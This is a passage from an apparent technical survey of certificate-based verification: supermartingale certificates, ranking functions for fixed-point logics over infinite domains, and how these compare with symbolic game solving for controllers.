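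In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) closed this gap for systems with countably many states. They reduce a specification to proofs that a run eventually enters certain regions and never leaves them. Every such system that satisfies an ω-regular specification with probability 1 then has a certificate. But a solver still has to find the certificate, and can miss it if it searches only for functions of a particular form, such as linear ones.

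### Games with infinitely many states

Zielonka's algorithm relies on a finite number of states, since each recursive call works on a smaller game. *Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics* (Kura and Unno, 2026) uses rankings to solve games over unbounded integers and other infinite domains.

They start with a program that subtracts 1 from an integer *x* until it reaches 0. The set of values from which it stops is the least solution of

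*X*(*x*) ⇔ *x* = 0 ∨ *X*(*x* − 1).

To prove that 100 belongs to this set, we look for a set *X*′ that contains 100 and a relation *R* that no infinite chain can follow, such that every *x* in *X*′ satisfies

*x* = 0 ∨ (*X*′(*x* − 1) ∧ *R*(*x*, *x* − 1)).

We can take *X*′ to be the non-negative integers and let *R*(*x*, *y*) mean *x* > *y* ≥ 0. *X*′ is an invariant and *R* guarantees progress, so the termination problem becomes a safety problem with one additional condition.

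Many specifications nest least and greatest fixpoints, as in the formula for Even's winning region. For these specifications, Kura and Unno replace *R* with a relation they can build from Jurdziński's progress measures. A solution of the resulting constraints gives a positional winning strategy, and a solution exists whenever the original formula is true. But no solver can always find one, because program termination is undecidable.

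### How certificates compare with game solving

| | Symbolic game solving | Trained ranking function | Supermartingale certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof found | Odd wins, if the solver finishes | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Counterexample | a winning strategy for Odd | a transition that breaks the proposed ranking | none |
| Model of the environment | all possible moves, over finitely many states | a formula for one step | a formula for one step, with the probabilities of disturbances |
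| Size reached | 46 billion states, in Connect Four | hardware designs on which all other tools ran out of time | infinitely many states, but one main variable |

If a finite system meets its specification, a ranking exists, but training may not find it. The 2024 method failed on all ten tasks for a video display controller because training got stuck, although a commercial tool proved all ten. The 2025 method can show that no weights fit the collected transitions, but a larger network might still succeed. The tool by Henzinger and colleagues returns "Unknown" when it finds no certificate.

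A transition that breaks the ranking usually points to an error in the ranks rather than a fault in the controller. Suppose training for controller B gives v1 rank 1 and v5 rank 2. The solver would return the move from v1 to v5, even though that move is correct behaviour. For controller A, the solver could return the moves from v1 to v2, v2 to v3 and v3 to v1 in successive rounds. Together these moves form a cycle that is a real counterexample, so it would make sense to search the collected transitions for reachable cycles whenever training fails.

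All these methods rely on a correct model of the environment, but a ranking function does not need a finite abstraction, which is its main advantage for controllers with continuous inputs. Unlike the other methods, supermartingale certificates require the probability of each disturbance, because the average change in rank depends on it. Henzinger and colleagues also require the controller to be a polynomial, which excludes ordinary neural networks.

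The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard it is to find a certificate. The conveyor's ranking is equally simple for a thousand states or infinitely many. For the robot that has to reach its charging station among four moving obstacles, distance to the station is not a valid rank, because the robot sometimes has to move away to avoid a collision. A valid rank has to account for every way the obstacles can delay the robot, and may depend on all their positions at once.
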